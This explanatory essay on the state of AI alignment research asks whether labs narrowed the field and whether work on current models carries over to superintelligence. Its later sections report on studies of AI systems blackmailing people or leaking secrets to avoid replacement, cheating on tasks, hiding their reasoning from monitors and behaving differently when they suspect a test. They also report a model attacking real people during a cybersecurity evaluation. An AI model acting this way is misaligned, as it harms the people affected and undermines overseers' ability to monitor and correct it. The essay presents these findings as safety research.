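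The usual objection to theory is that it takes too long. Irving expects superintelligence in perhaps two or three years, and mathematicians can easily spend that long on one problem. Resolution answers that AI may now speed up theory more than it speeds up experiments.

Resolution's founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". AI systems improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, because developers can reward success automatically. Computers can check proofs, but people have to judge whether an experiment on one model applies to a future model. Theory also gives researchers another way to catch false progress, since an idea has to hold up under both an attempted proof and an experiment.

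Their main evidence comes from a geometry problem on which an AI system proved the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős wrong in 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. Erdős thought that cleverer arrangements could do only slightly better, with the number of pairs growing barely faster than the number of points.

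This is impressive, but Erdős had already stated the problem precisely, and alignment theorists mostly don't have precise problems yet. Resolution admits that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that AI systems are still worse at it than the best people. Irving hopes that the right definitions are fairly simple and that nobody has found them because so few people have looked. If so, people could concentrate on definitions while AI systems try out conjectures and look for counterexamples.

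The debate papers show why definitions matter. The first version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the researchers had defined a stable argument. Three of them found it and published a corrected version in July 2026. Proof-checking software could have caught the error, but it couldn't have determined whether the new definition describes the arguments people actually need to judge.

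Irving also co-wrote the best case against relying on automation, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It argues that alignment research done by AIs could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the AIs aren't scheming, which is close to Wentworth's worry.

Much of alignment research consists of what some critics call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard and on which people make systematic errors of judgment. One such task is deciding how far a test result from a weak model applies to a stronger one. If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI system might put a test for scheming in a file with "scheming test" in its name,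 so the model being tested can see what the test is for.

Combining evidence from different tests is another such task. Suppose three tests would each miss a misaligned model 10% of the time. All three would miss it in only 1 of 1,000 cases if the tests are independent, but in 1 of 10 if they share the same blind spot. Copies of the same AI model working as researchers are especially likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more studies than anyone can compare.

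There is good evidence that automation works on easier problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the experiment in which Claude found fixes for ten kinds of failure, and compares its work with that of 28 people who had published on those failures. But the experiment covers only problems that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. The researchers, citing Bowkis and colleagues, say the results may not extend to open-ended work. Theory might avoid this limitation where a proof can replace human judgment, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real system.

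Resolution says it isn't confident that automation will work in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, he said he expected aligning a superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). Christiano, who leads ARC and has now joined OpenAI's board, told Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while rapidly improving themselves, according to Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

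Irving thinks mistakes in that period will be much more serious for alignment than for the rest of AI research. Developers notice when a mistake has left a model weak, and they try again, but they may not notice that a mistake has left it misaligned until they have deployed it.

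## Did the labs cause the change, or did the technology?

Few safety researchers work on theoretical problems such as proving theorems about debate, even outside the labs. A lab with a model to release has little use for such a theorem, but that may not explain why so few people do this work. To show that working at a company is the cause, we would need to explain how it changes what people study and show that the same people would have chosen different problems elsewhere.

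### How an employer can steer research without giving orders

Sam Altman has said that he very rarely gets anybody at OpenAI to work on anything, and that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". The remark appears in a yearly survey of AI safety work by Arb Research, a small research group. Kahn's sources would probably add that managers can shape research by refusing to give it chips. Even if Altman is right and nobody at a lab tells researchers what to study, the company could still influence their choices in at least five ways.

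One possible cause is that urgent work at the labs can displace theoretical research, which doesn't have a launch deadline. If testers find that next month's model lies about what it has done, it would be irresponsible not to drop other work and fix it, and the same is true at the next launch. The evidence for this is testimony, mainly from Resolution's founders and from David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI. They are credible witnesses to the pressure, but their accounts don't show how much long-range research people would have done without it.

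Access to unreleased models is a better-supported explanation, because DeepMind's interpretability team and OpenAI both recommend doing the research one is best placed to do. This access helps little with theoretical work, so even a researcher who cares only about superintelligence has a reason to study a company's models after joining it.

The third possibility is that labs reward researchers for results that go into products. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Delaney and colleagues analysed what a company gains from each kind of research, but their analysis doesn't show that someone who improves Claude gets promoted faster than someone who proves a theorem. Records of pay and promotions would be direct evidence, but companies keep them private.

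*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) offers a little indirect evidence against it. The paper examined more than 32 million citations in US patents and found that companies' patents rarely cite research on the ethical, social and legal side of AI. If companies supported such research only when it fed into products, one might expect more of these citations. But a lab can change how its model behaves without patenting anything, so patent citations are weak evidence about post-training.

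Limits on publication are easier to document. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) reports that Google opposed the publication of a paper on the risks of large language models, and that the dispute eventually led to the dismissal of two of its leading ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Joe Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish about his work there. It is less clear how such limits affect which problems researchers choose. A researcher who wants to avoid trouble might stay away from work that could produce embarrassing findings about the company's models and turn to theory instead, or to interpretability, which Delaney and colleagues thought relatively unproblematic to publish.

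Finally, researchers choose where to work. Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he wanted to help shape Claude, and Resolution's founders stayed independent because they wanted to do theory. If all researchers chose this way, the labs would employ almost no theorists, even if no employer had changed anyone's mind. These examples show that such sorting happens, but finding out how common it is would require data on what many researchers worked on before they joined a lab and after they left.

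### Has the rest of AI narrowed?

Company influence on AI research in general is easier to study, because there are far more papers. Klinger and colleagues started with 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. A program then grouped words that tended to appear together in the abstracts into topics. After discarding the vaguest topics, they had more than 550, on subjects such as advertising, medical scans and the law.

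They measured diversity in three ways. One of these, the Rao-Stirling index, multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Topics are close together if they often appear in the same papers. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 1. If each has half the papers, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, counting the pair once. If one topic grows to 90%, the index falls to 0.09. The index also falls if the topics move closer together. With an equal split at a distance of 0.2, it is 0.05.

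By this measure, AI research became much more diverse after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, but stopped diversifying in about 2017. Papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest. The gap remained in repeated samples of 1,000 papers from each group, so it wasn't just because companies had written fewer papers. Companies concentrated on areas such as language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning, and did relatively little on health, ethics or law.

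Companies took part in a minority of the papers, but those papers had about 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the others. The company papers still had more citations after adjusting for topic and age. Companies could therefore have narrowed other people's research as well as their own, though a citation doesn't show that the cited paper led anyone to change topic.

This sounds a lot like the complaint about alignment, but the case against companies is weaker at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each had published. Companies still looked narrower on most measures, but the difference was often too small to distinguish from chance. The narrowest group included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced them.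 Or perhaps the strongest research groups tend to concentrate on whatever is working, whoever funds them.

The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and the topics are too broad to answer this question. Even if every alignment theorist had switched to language models, the diversity of AI research as a whole would hardly have changed. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim it shows what companies caused.

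There is better evidence about how much of the talent and computing power companies control. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published an article about this in the journal Science, which MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces (IDE is the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy). They combined data on hiring, conference papers, model sizes and benchmark results:

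| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry, alone or with universities, had the best model | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

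In 2021, image-recognition models from industry were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. A university researcher who wanted to study the most capable systems usually had to use one that a company had built, and could do so only if the company allowed it.

But none of these numbers measure what the PhDs worked on. A company could hire 70% of them and assign them all to agent foundations. The article is good evidence that companies can steer the field, and it gives reasons to worry that they will, but it doesn't show that alignment researchers would have chosen other problems at a university.

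Ahmed and colleagues do compare topics, using about 680,000 company papers and 5.3 million papers from 100 leading American universities, all published between 2010 and 2022. Only 34.5% of the firms that published on AI had published anything on its ethical and social implications, and the companies' papers on these subjects covered fewer topics than the universities' did. This finding is closer to Jessica Dai's complaint about AI companies than to Resolution's. The average firm in the study is also very different from a frontier lab, and the researchers single out Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that have done substantive work.

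### Sponsors in health research

Researchers have studied corporate influence on health for much longer. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and her colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether industry sponsors affect which questions researchers ask. They set aside the better-known problem of sponsors affecting results. They searched three large databases for studies in any field and found 36. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, 19 of these showed that industry tends to favour research on things it can commercialise.

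Those 19 studies compared topics by sponsor. Another seven used companies' internal documents, which showed strategies for reshaping whole fields to support the industry's position on policy and in court. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could affect what they studied.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, an earlier study by Fabbri, reports that 40% of the food-industry projects she examined were about a lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. Even if every exercise study were accurate, together they could mislead people about why they are gaining weight. Similarly, if labs pay for hundreds of sound studies of alignment problems they can fix, people may come to think that those are the main problems.

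The comparison with food companies is weaker than it looks. A food company gains when researchers don't study the harm its product does. An AI lab also has reasons to avoid studying harm, but its customers want a model that follows instructions, and many of its employees are afraid of what they are building. A lab can therefore want a lot of alignment research and still want the wrong mix. Food companies also had no equivalent of the language model, a new technology that gave everyone in alignment research a reason to change topics at about the same time.

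The comparisons of topics by sponsor also can't separate influence from selection. A company that funds research on exercise may have persuaded scientists to switch from nutrition, or it may have found scientists who already studied exercise. Internal documents can settle this when they show what the company was trying to do. The nearest equivalent for the AI labs is Kahn's account of the Superalignment team, which relies on six anonymous sources rather than documents.

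Even within health and science policy, people disagree about how far industry skews research. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites some studies that found that working with industry biased universities towards private needs, and others that found no significant effect. It also points out that asking researchers is a flawed method, because they may not notice what has influenced them. This problem applies to Carlsmith, who admitted as much, and to the interpretability teams that explained their own changes of direction, but equally to researchers who are sure they left a lab for purely intellectual reasons.

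### Explanations that don't need an employer

The simplest rival explanation is that language models turned out to be the likely route to advanced AI. One respondent to *PSA* thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because it is hard to see how theory fits in with language models. In this account, people used to assume that building AGI would require a deep understanding of intelligence, and hoped that the same understanding would show them how to control AGI. Developers then made enormous progress by trial and error, with a lot of data and computing power, so alignment researchers started working by trial and error too.

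Another respondent objected that many theorists had expected language models to scale to AGI, and that it is reasonably clear how the Alignment Research Center's work applies to these models. This seems right about ARC, and Paul Christiano had already argued in 2016 for preparing for prosaic AI. But the objection doesn't apply to all theoretical work. The success of language models gave people a good reason to doubt that they needed MIRI's account of an ideal agent, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they needed a way to estimate rare failures in a network.

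The discussion then turned to whether sciences usually start with theory, with nuclear reactors as an example. Before anyone had built a working reactor, physicists knew that a chain reaction would grow if each round of fissions caused a larger one. But they couldn't calculate from first principles whether a particular pile of uranium would do this, partly because it depended on tiny impurities, so they had to build test piles and measure. This history can be used to argue for more alignment theory, because physicists understood the chain reaction before they built a reactor, or for more experiments, because they still needed the test piles. It's also unclear whether alignment researchers know as much about their subject as those physicists did about theirs.

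Shorter timelines are another explanation. There is less point in starting a ten-year project if you think superintelligence is three years away. MIRI's leaders gave lack of time as a reason for cutting back research, and DeepMind's interpretability team gave it as one reason for wanting quicker results. But short timelines don't fully explain the change, since Irving expects superintelligence soon and started an organisation to do theory anyway.

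Theoretical work at MIRI and ARC had also produced less than people hoped, so a young researcher in 2022 could reasonably decide to work on something else. Theorists can reply that a few dozen people working on theory was hardly a fair test of it.

Finally, better models let people run experiments on questions that used to be hypothetical. In 2018 the inventors of debate had to test it on pictures of digits. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 11 papers on evaluating what models understand about themselves and their situation, such as whether they are being tested. Nobody could have run those experiments when MIRI wrote its agenda. One respondent to *PSA* thinks ARC does some of the most promising work, but would suggest model organisms of misalignment to someone who asked how best to work on alignment. A researcher who took this advice would move to current models without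 giving up on the long-range problem.

The labs are behind all of these explanations in the sense that they built the language models that shortened people's timelines. But that influence doesn't depend on employing the researchers. A professor who has never worked for a company can change topics after reading about a new model. If that is mostly what happened, paying alignment researchers to work outside the labs would not have prevented the change.

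### The same choice for different reasons

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. A theory project takes five years and has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 100. A project on current models takes one year and has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 5. Assume that repeating the short project would add nothing, since otherwise she could do it five times in the time the theory project takes.

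The theory project has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and the current-model project has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 = 3, so she should choose theory.

Now suppose she works for a company that gains an extra 4 if the current-model project succeeds, and she values that gain as much as the result itself. The project is now worth 0.6 × (5 + 4) = 5.4, so she chooses it over theory. Critics of the labs have something like this in mind.

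Now suppose there is no company, but each year there is a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence and she runs out of time. The theory project needs five years, and her chance of having them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which reduces the project's value to about 1.6. The short project needs only one year and is still worth 2.4, so she makes the same choice without any commercial motive.

The other explanations can produce it too:

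| What changes | Theory | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **5** | 3 |
| The company gains 4 if the current-model project succeeds | 5 | **5.4** |
| Time runs out with a 20% chance each year | 1.6 | **2.4** |
| Theory looks harder, and its chance of success falls to 2% | 2 | **3** |
| Better models double the value of the experiment | 5 | **6** |

You can't infer a researcher's motive from her choice to work on current models, and she may not know it herself. If she works at a lab and expects superintelligence soon, she will probably say she chose the project because time is short, and she may well believe that.

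The causes can also work together. Suppose the company gains only 1, and the yearly chance that time runs out is only 10%. The company's gain alone would raise the current-model project to 3.6, still below theory's 5. The shortage of time alone would leave theory slightly ahead, at 2.95 to 2.7. With both, the current-model project wins by 3.24 to 2.95. She would have stayed with theory if either cause had been missing, so there is no good answer to whether the lab or the technology caused her decision.

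A similar researcher at a university or nonprofit would be just as short of time but wouldn't get the same commercial benefit, so it would help to know whether she switched too.

### What researchers outside the labs did

Since 2023, Arb Research has published yearly surveys that list the active research agendas inside and outside the labs, the people working on them, and some of their output. These surveys are the best available guide to this question, although Arb's reviewers call them shallow and spend only an hour or two on each entry.

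Some researchers outside the labs did move towards current models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes shard theory, an attempt to understand an agent's values as a collection of separate influences, as "now more of an empirical ML agenda". Cadenza had switched from interpreting the concepts inside models to detecting when language models are dishonest. Its three volunteers funded themselves, though they hoped labs would use the results. The survey lists MIRI, which had mostly given up research by then, as a governance organisation.

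Control research, which prepares for AI systems that may be plotting against their developers, is an even better example. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* reports that the first survey had already noticed a turn towards control and away from alignment, and it lists Redwood Research, a nonprofit with about nine people on the subject, as the main group. Delaney and colleagues' count of lab papers up to July 2024 included none on control. If the labs had been pulling the rest of the field along, you would expect them to have got there first. (Control is not a clean case of narrowing, since the danger is partly a long-range one, but it does mean working around the alignment problem instead of solving it.)

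Meanwhile, researchers outside the labs continued to do a lot of theory. The 2024 survey lists 11 theory agendas, not counting those about cooperation. ARC, John Wentworth and several tiny independent groups ran most of them, with DeepMind the main exception. The survey's estimates for these agendas add up to between 14 and 86 full-time people, though it probably counts some of them twice. It estimates that more than 1,000 people worked on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model by adjusting its outputs. That work mostly happens in the labs' post-training teams.

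The gap is enormous even if these numbers are badly wrong, and they may be. A year later, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people worked on iterative alignment "in some sense", about half the earlier figure, while also estimating that the field was growing by about 20% a year. It is very unlikely that half the people in the largest category had left. The survey had also changed its categories and grown from about 300 links to 800, partly because the reviewers looked harder, so changes in the number of papers between years mean very little.

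The technology probably explains much of the direction of the change, because people with no lab job moved the same way, some of them early. The labs probably explain much of its size, since universities and nonprofits could hardly have paid for hundreds of post-training staff and would have had few frontier models for them to train. But this growth in staff need not have taken anyone away from theory.

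Finding that outsiders' research shifted too doesn't rule out the labs as a cause, because the labs may have influenced what outsiders study. Outsiders often depend on the labs for models, and many hope to work there one day. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, took money from two of OpenAI's cofounders and hoped that labs would invite it in to improve how they work. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes the same problem in medicine, where studies that look only at researchers' direct links with companies can miss the companies' effect on everyone else in the field.

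Outsiders also share other influences. Open Philanthropy funded Redwood, Apollo Research and many of the other groups in the 2024 survey, so a change in one foundation's views could change what a good part of the field works on. One respondent to *PSA* thought that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, all predictably undervalue foundational work. If so, some of the neglect comes from the field's own habits.

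A better study would follow individual people. Suppose it compared 100 alignment researchers who joined a lab in 2023 with 100 who had similar records but didn't join, and that 40 in each group had been doing theory. By 2026, 10 of those who joined and 25 of those who didn't are still doing it. The number of theorists fell by 30 in the labs and by 15 outside them. The technology, or something else that affected everyone, might explain 15 of the 30, and the labs would then be responsible for the other 15.

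That estimate would be too low if the labs also influenced the outsiders, and too high if the people who joined were already losing interest in theory, which may be why they applied. Comparing joiners with outsiders whose papers were moving in the same direction before 2023 would reduce the second error.

Klinger and colleagues proposed this kind of study for AI in general, to see whether researchers change topic after they leave a university for a company. In alignment, the hardest part would be finding out what researchers work on after they join a lab. A theorist who stops publishing after joining might have switched to making the next model more honest, or might still be working on the same theoretical problem.

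## Does work on current models help with far more capable ones?

If a theorist joins a lab and starts working on making its next model more honest, the field has one fewer theorist. How much harm that does depends largely on whether what she learns also applies to far more capable models.

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett started an argument about this in June 2026 with *PSA*, whose original title said that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was trying to work out directly how to align superintelligence. After people replied, they added that much, and perhaps all, of the community's other work is ultimately meant to lead to aligned superintelligence, but less directly. They took no position on whether this was a mistake, and had said from the start that some production alignment might help with the harder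 problem.

The commenter who counted a few hundred people doing direct alignment work argued that many of today's methods and lessons will probably stay important as AI becomes more powerful, and that it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. They also wanted more investment in foundations, because they saw a real chance that the incremental methods will break down once AI starts improving itself very quickly, or will never work particularly well.

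Some of the disagreement was about which systems alignment methods need to work on. Another respondent to *PSA* pointed out that people could be looking for methods that work at any level of capability, or only on the earliest superintelligent systems. Aligning just the earliest ones might be much easier, and it could be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors.

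### The argument for carry-over

Many people who work on current models hope to align the next model, use it to help align the one after that, and continue until they reach superintelligence. The commenter called this "building the plane as we fly it". Spelled out, the plan needs something like these premises:

1. Developers can align a current model well enough to trust its help with alignment research.
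2. Most of what works on one model still works on the next.
3. Each model helps enough to make up for its successor being harder to align.
4. When a step goes wrong, people notice and repair it before it does irreversible damage.

Human feedback is a good example of a method that lasted. Researchers used it to train simulated robots in 2017 and still use it to train today's assistants. But during that time, people could still judge most of what the models produced.

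Help from AI can be useful without being enough. If a model makes its developers three times as productive, but its successor takes five times as much work to align, they will have fallen behind. They could spend longer on the successor, but only if their competitors let them slow down.

The plan also has to work at every step. Suppose it takes ten models to get from today's to a superintelligence, and each has a 5% chance of coming out misaligned. If nobody catches a failure, the chance that all ten are aligned is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers catch and repair four out of five failures, the risk per model falls to 1%, and the chance that all ten are aligned rises to about 90%. If they do this for the first five models but catch no failures in the last five, because those models hide their faults too well, the chance is about 74%. So it matters a great deal whether people can still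 detect failures in the later models, where detection is hardest.

### Why it might not carry over

One objection is that people who set out to align current systems will tend to choose methods that don't scale to more capable ones. A respondent to *PSA* said that "the low-hanging fruit now is stuff that depends on the model being weak", but wasn't sure how much to believe this.

A company might stop its model from cheating on programming tasks by having a second model read every change and reject the suspicious ones. This works if the first model is bad at hiding its cheating. A team with a launch next month has little reason to prefer a slower fix that would also work on a model that hides its cheating well. After several launches, the company may have many methods that all depend on its models being bad at hiding what they do.

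A defender of the plan can reply that a method only has to work until the next model is ready to help find a better one. That is a reasonable answer if the method fails gradually or visibly, but a poor one if it keeps producing reassuring results after it has stopped working.

The other main objection is that after some failures, people get no second try. People normally learn to make a technology safe by seeing how it fails, but a superintelligence that wanted to stop people from correcting it might succeed the first time. One respondent admitted that theory without experiments has a poor record, but saw no way to experiment on a superintelligence without building "the thing that kills us". The respondent therefore preferred theory, while thinking it probably wouldn't work.

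Experiments on weaker models are meant to avoid this choice. Someone else replied with the usual argument for them, that people can delay superintelligence only for so long, so learning from weaker systems is the only realistic option. That is a reason to do the experiments, but it doesn't show that they will be enough.

### Barak's hopeful graphs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, set out a more optimistic view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). The graphs show Barak's impressions and contain no data.

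Barak says models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But alignment isn't improving fast enough to keep up with what people use the models for. Suppose a model makes 1,000 important decisions a day and gets 1% of them badly wrong, making 10 serious mistakes. If its successor has half the error rate but makes 10,000 such decisions a day, it makes 50 serious mistakes and does more damage despite being better aligned.

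Barak also rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He thinks AI can help with the many rounds of experiments needed to improve honesty, monitoring and how well models follow people's intentions, but won't be "a magic bullet". He also argues that people can't wait for AI to solve the problem, because companies will keep using it for increasingly important work in the meantime. His case for studying current models differs from Leike's because, if Barak is right, the experiments are worth doing even if nobody ever builds a trustworthy automated alignment researcher.

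Barak thinks the best news is that alignment has kept improving even though people can arguably no longer supervise models reliably at the scale required. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, warned that training on human feedback would probably not scale to superhuman models. Barak thinks this problem could have stalled progress but didn't, partly because models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use some models to monitor others. If models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

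Several readers thought this was too hopeful. One pointed out that hardly anyone had predicted trouble this early, since the worry had always been about systems beyond human ability. Models have since passed people in some areas, notably proving theorems, but a computer can check a proof. The difficult case is work beyond human ability that neither people nor machines can check.

Another reader complained that Barak was confusing detected misalignment with total misalignment. Companies fix the problems they can see, so their models will look better regardless of what happens to the problems they can't see. Suppose a model has 100 faults, tests can reveal 60 of them, and the company fixes 55 of those 60. The tests now reveal only 5 faults, a drop of more than 90%, but the model still has 45.

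Barak replied that tests and monitoring are imperfect but still useful, so the gap between measured and real alignment must be limited. He also drew graphs for the two cases that seemed to worry his critics. In one, future models develop long-term goals of their own and are clever enough to hide them. In the other, current models already have such goals. Measurements so far would look much the same in both cases as in Barak's own graph, so the improvement he describes can't settle the argument.

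### Training that reaches unfamiliar situations

Researchers can test part of the carry-over argument today by checking whether alignment training works in situations unlike those it covered. Kutasov and colleagues did this when they tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people. Training on close copies of a blackmail test had improved Claude's score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits, so they tried material much less like the test.

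In the test, the AI itself faces a temptation, while in the new training examples a user faces one. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around someone's oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer that fits Claude's constitution, and doesn't have to take any action.

About 3 million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) reduced misbehaviour on the test to about 1%. The researchers had needed about 85 million tokens of close copies to do as well. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour.

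The quality of the advice accounted for most of the difference in misbehaviour. Claude drafted an answer to each question, then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed people because, in unfamiliar situations, it fell back on what it had learned from raw text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Its earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which it never had to use software tools. In one of the tests, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

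If that explanation is right, training on different stories should help. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefit of training on such documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

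The released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on close copies of the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. (Sonnet 4.5 is also the model whose perfect test results Lindsey's team found to be unreliable.)

These experiments are good evidence that some production alignment teaches more than how to pass a test. But they show a lesson carrying over from one situation to another, and the carry-over argument also depends on the methods working on much more capable models. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't believe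 the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They call aligning superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem".

### Teaching the reason before the behaviour

Examples of good behaviour often don't show which principle is behind them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the principle first. They train a model on artificial documents that discuss its specification, which describes how it should behave and why. They do this after the model has learned from raw text but before it learns from examples of good behaviour.

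To illustrate the idea, they trained two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Because the conversations were identical, the difference came from the explanations in the documents.

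The researchers then tried the method on a more serious problem. They trained two open models on short conversations about good behaviour, then tested each one in a scenario where it managed a company's email. There the model came across information that it might be replaced, and it could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. The table shows how often the models did something harmful.

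| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| After examples that include the assistant's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| After documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The advantage may not last with more data. On Qwen3-32B, training on examples with reasoning caught up when the researchers used many more examples, up to 80,000. Both methods brought misbehaviour close to zero, so the test was too easy to show which was better. Companies do very large amounts of this kind of training, so results at that scale matter more to them than results with little data.

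Another experiment compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules. With only the rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify doing harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values reduced it to 2%. The result is useful to anyone writing a company's specification. It is also relevant to aligning a superintelligence, since nobody can write a rule for every situation it might meet.

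The cheese experiment resembles the Alignment Research Center's problem with the diamond in the vault. In both, two different lessons fit the training examples equally well, and developers want the model to learn one of them. Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that developers can influence which one it learns, which is a real improvement on leaving it to chance. But they could check the result by asking the model about art or politics. In the vault problem, the honest and dishonest reporters give different answers only when people can't tell which answer is right, so nobody could run an equivalent check.

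### Failures that are harder to see

The plan also depends on people noticing when something has gone wrong, and recent evidence on this is discouraging. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces UK AISI's May 2026 report on how oversight of AI could get worse, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had tested for some of the changes the report described, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

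One of these properties is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, UK AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them show their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Pachocki and Lindsey describe the same trend at OpenAI and Anthropic.

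Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to. They still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and the test doesn't show how often they would do it without instructions. In another experiment, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions, but the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

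Both sides can cite this history. Reading a model's reasoning worked because models needed to write it down, so it is a clear example of a method that depends on a weakness. But the failure was fairly benign, because researchers expected it and measured it while monitors could still catch a lot, which gave developers time to look for something better. Still, it is worrying that oversight is getting harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight is more important than ever because "Alignment is not solved".

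### Models that suspect a test

Alignment tests are informative only if models behave similarly when nobody is testing them. In 96% of runs of one UK AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. But a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, directly compared how AI agents behaved in tests and in real use when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The right purpose moved its results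 in the opposite direction from the wrong purpose.

On this evidence, some test results may make models look less safe than they are. This offers only limited reassurance, because if a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the examiners want, its score partly measures how well it guesses this, and more capable models may guess better.

A small experiment on two successive Claude models suggests that a finding about one model may not hold even for the next. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced cheating from 57% to 53% with Claude Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% with Claude Fable 5.2. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days. But if the result holds up, anyone who had concluded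 from Fable 5.1 that such a sentence hardly matters would have been wrong about Fable 5.2.

Bad behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret too. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

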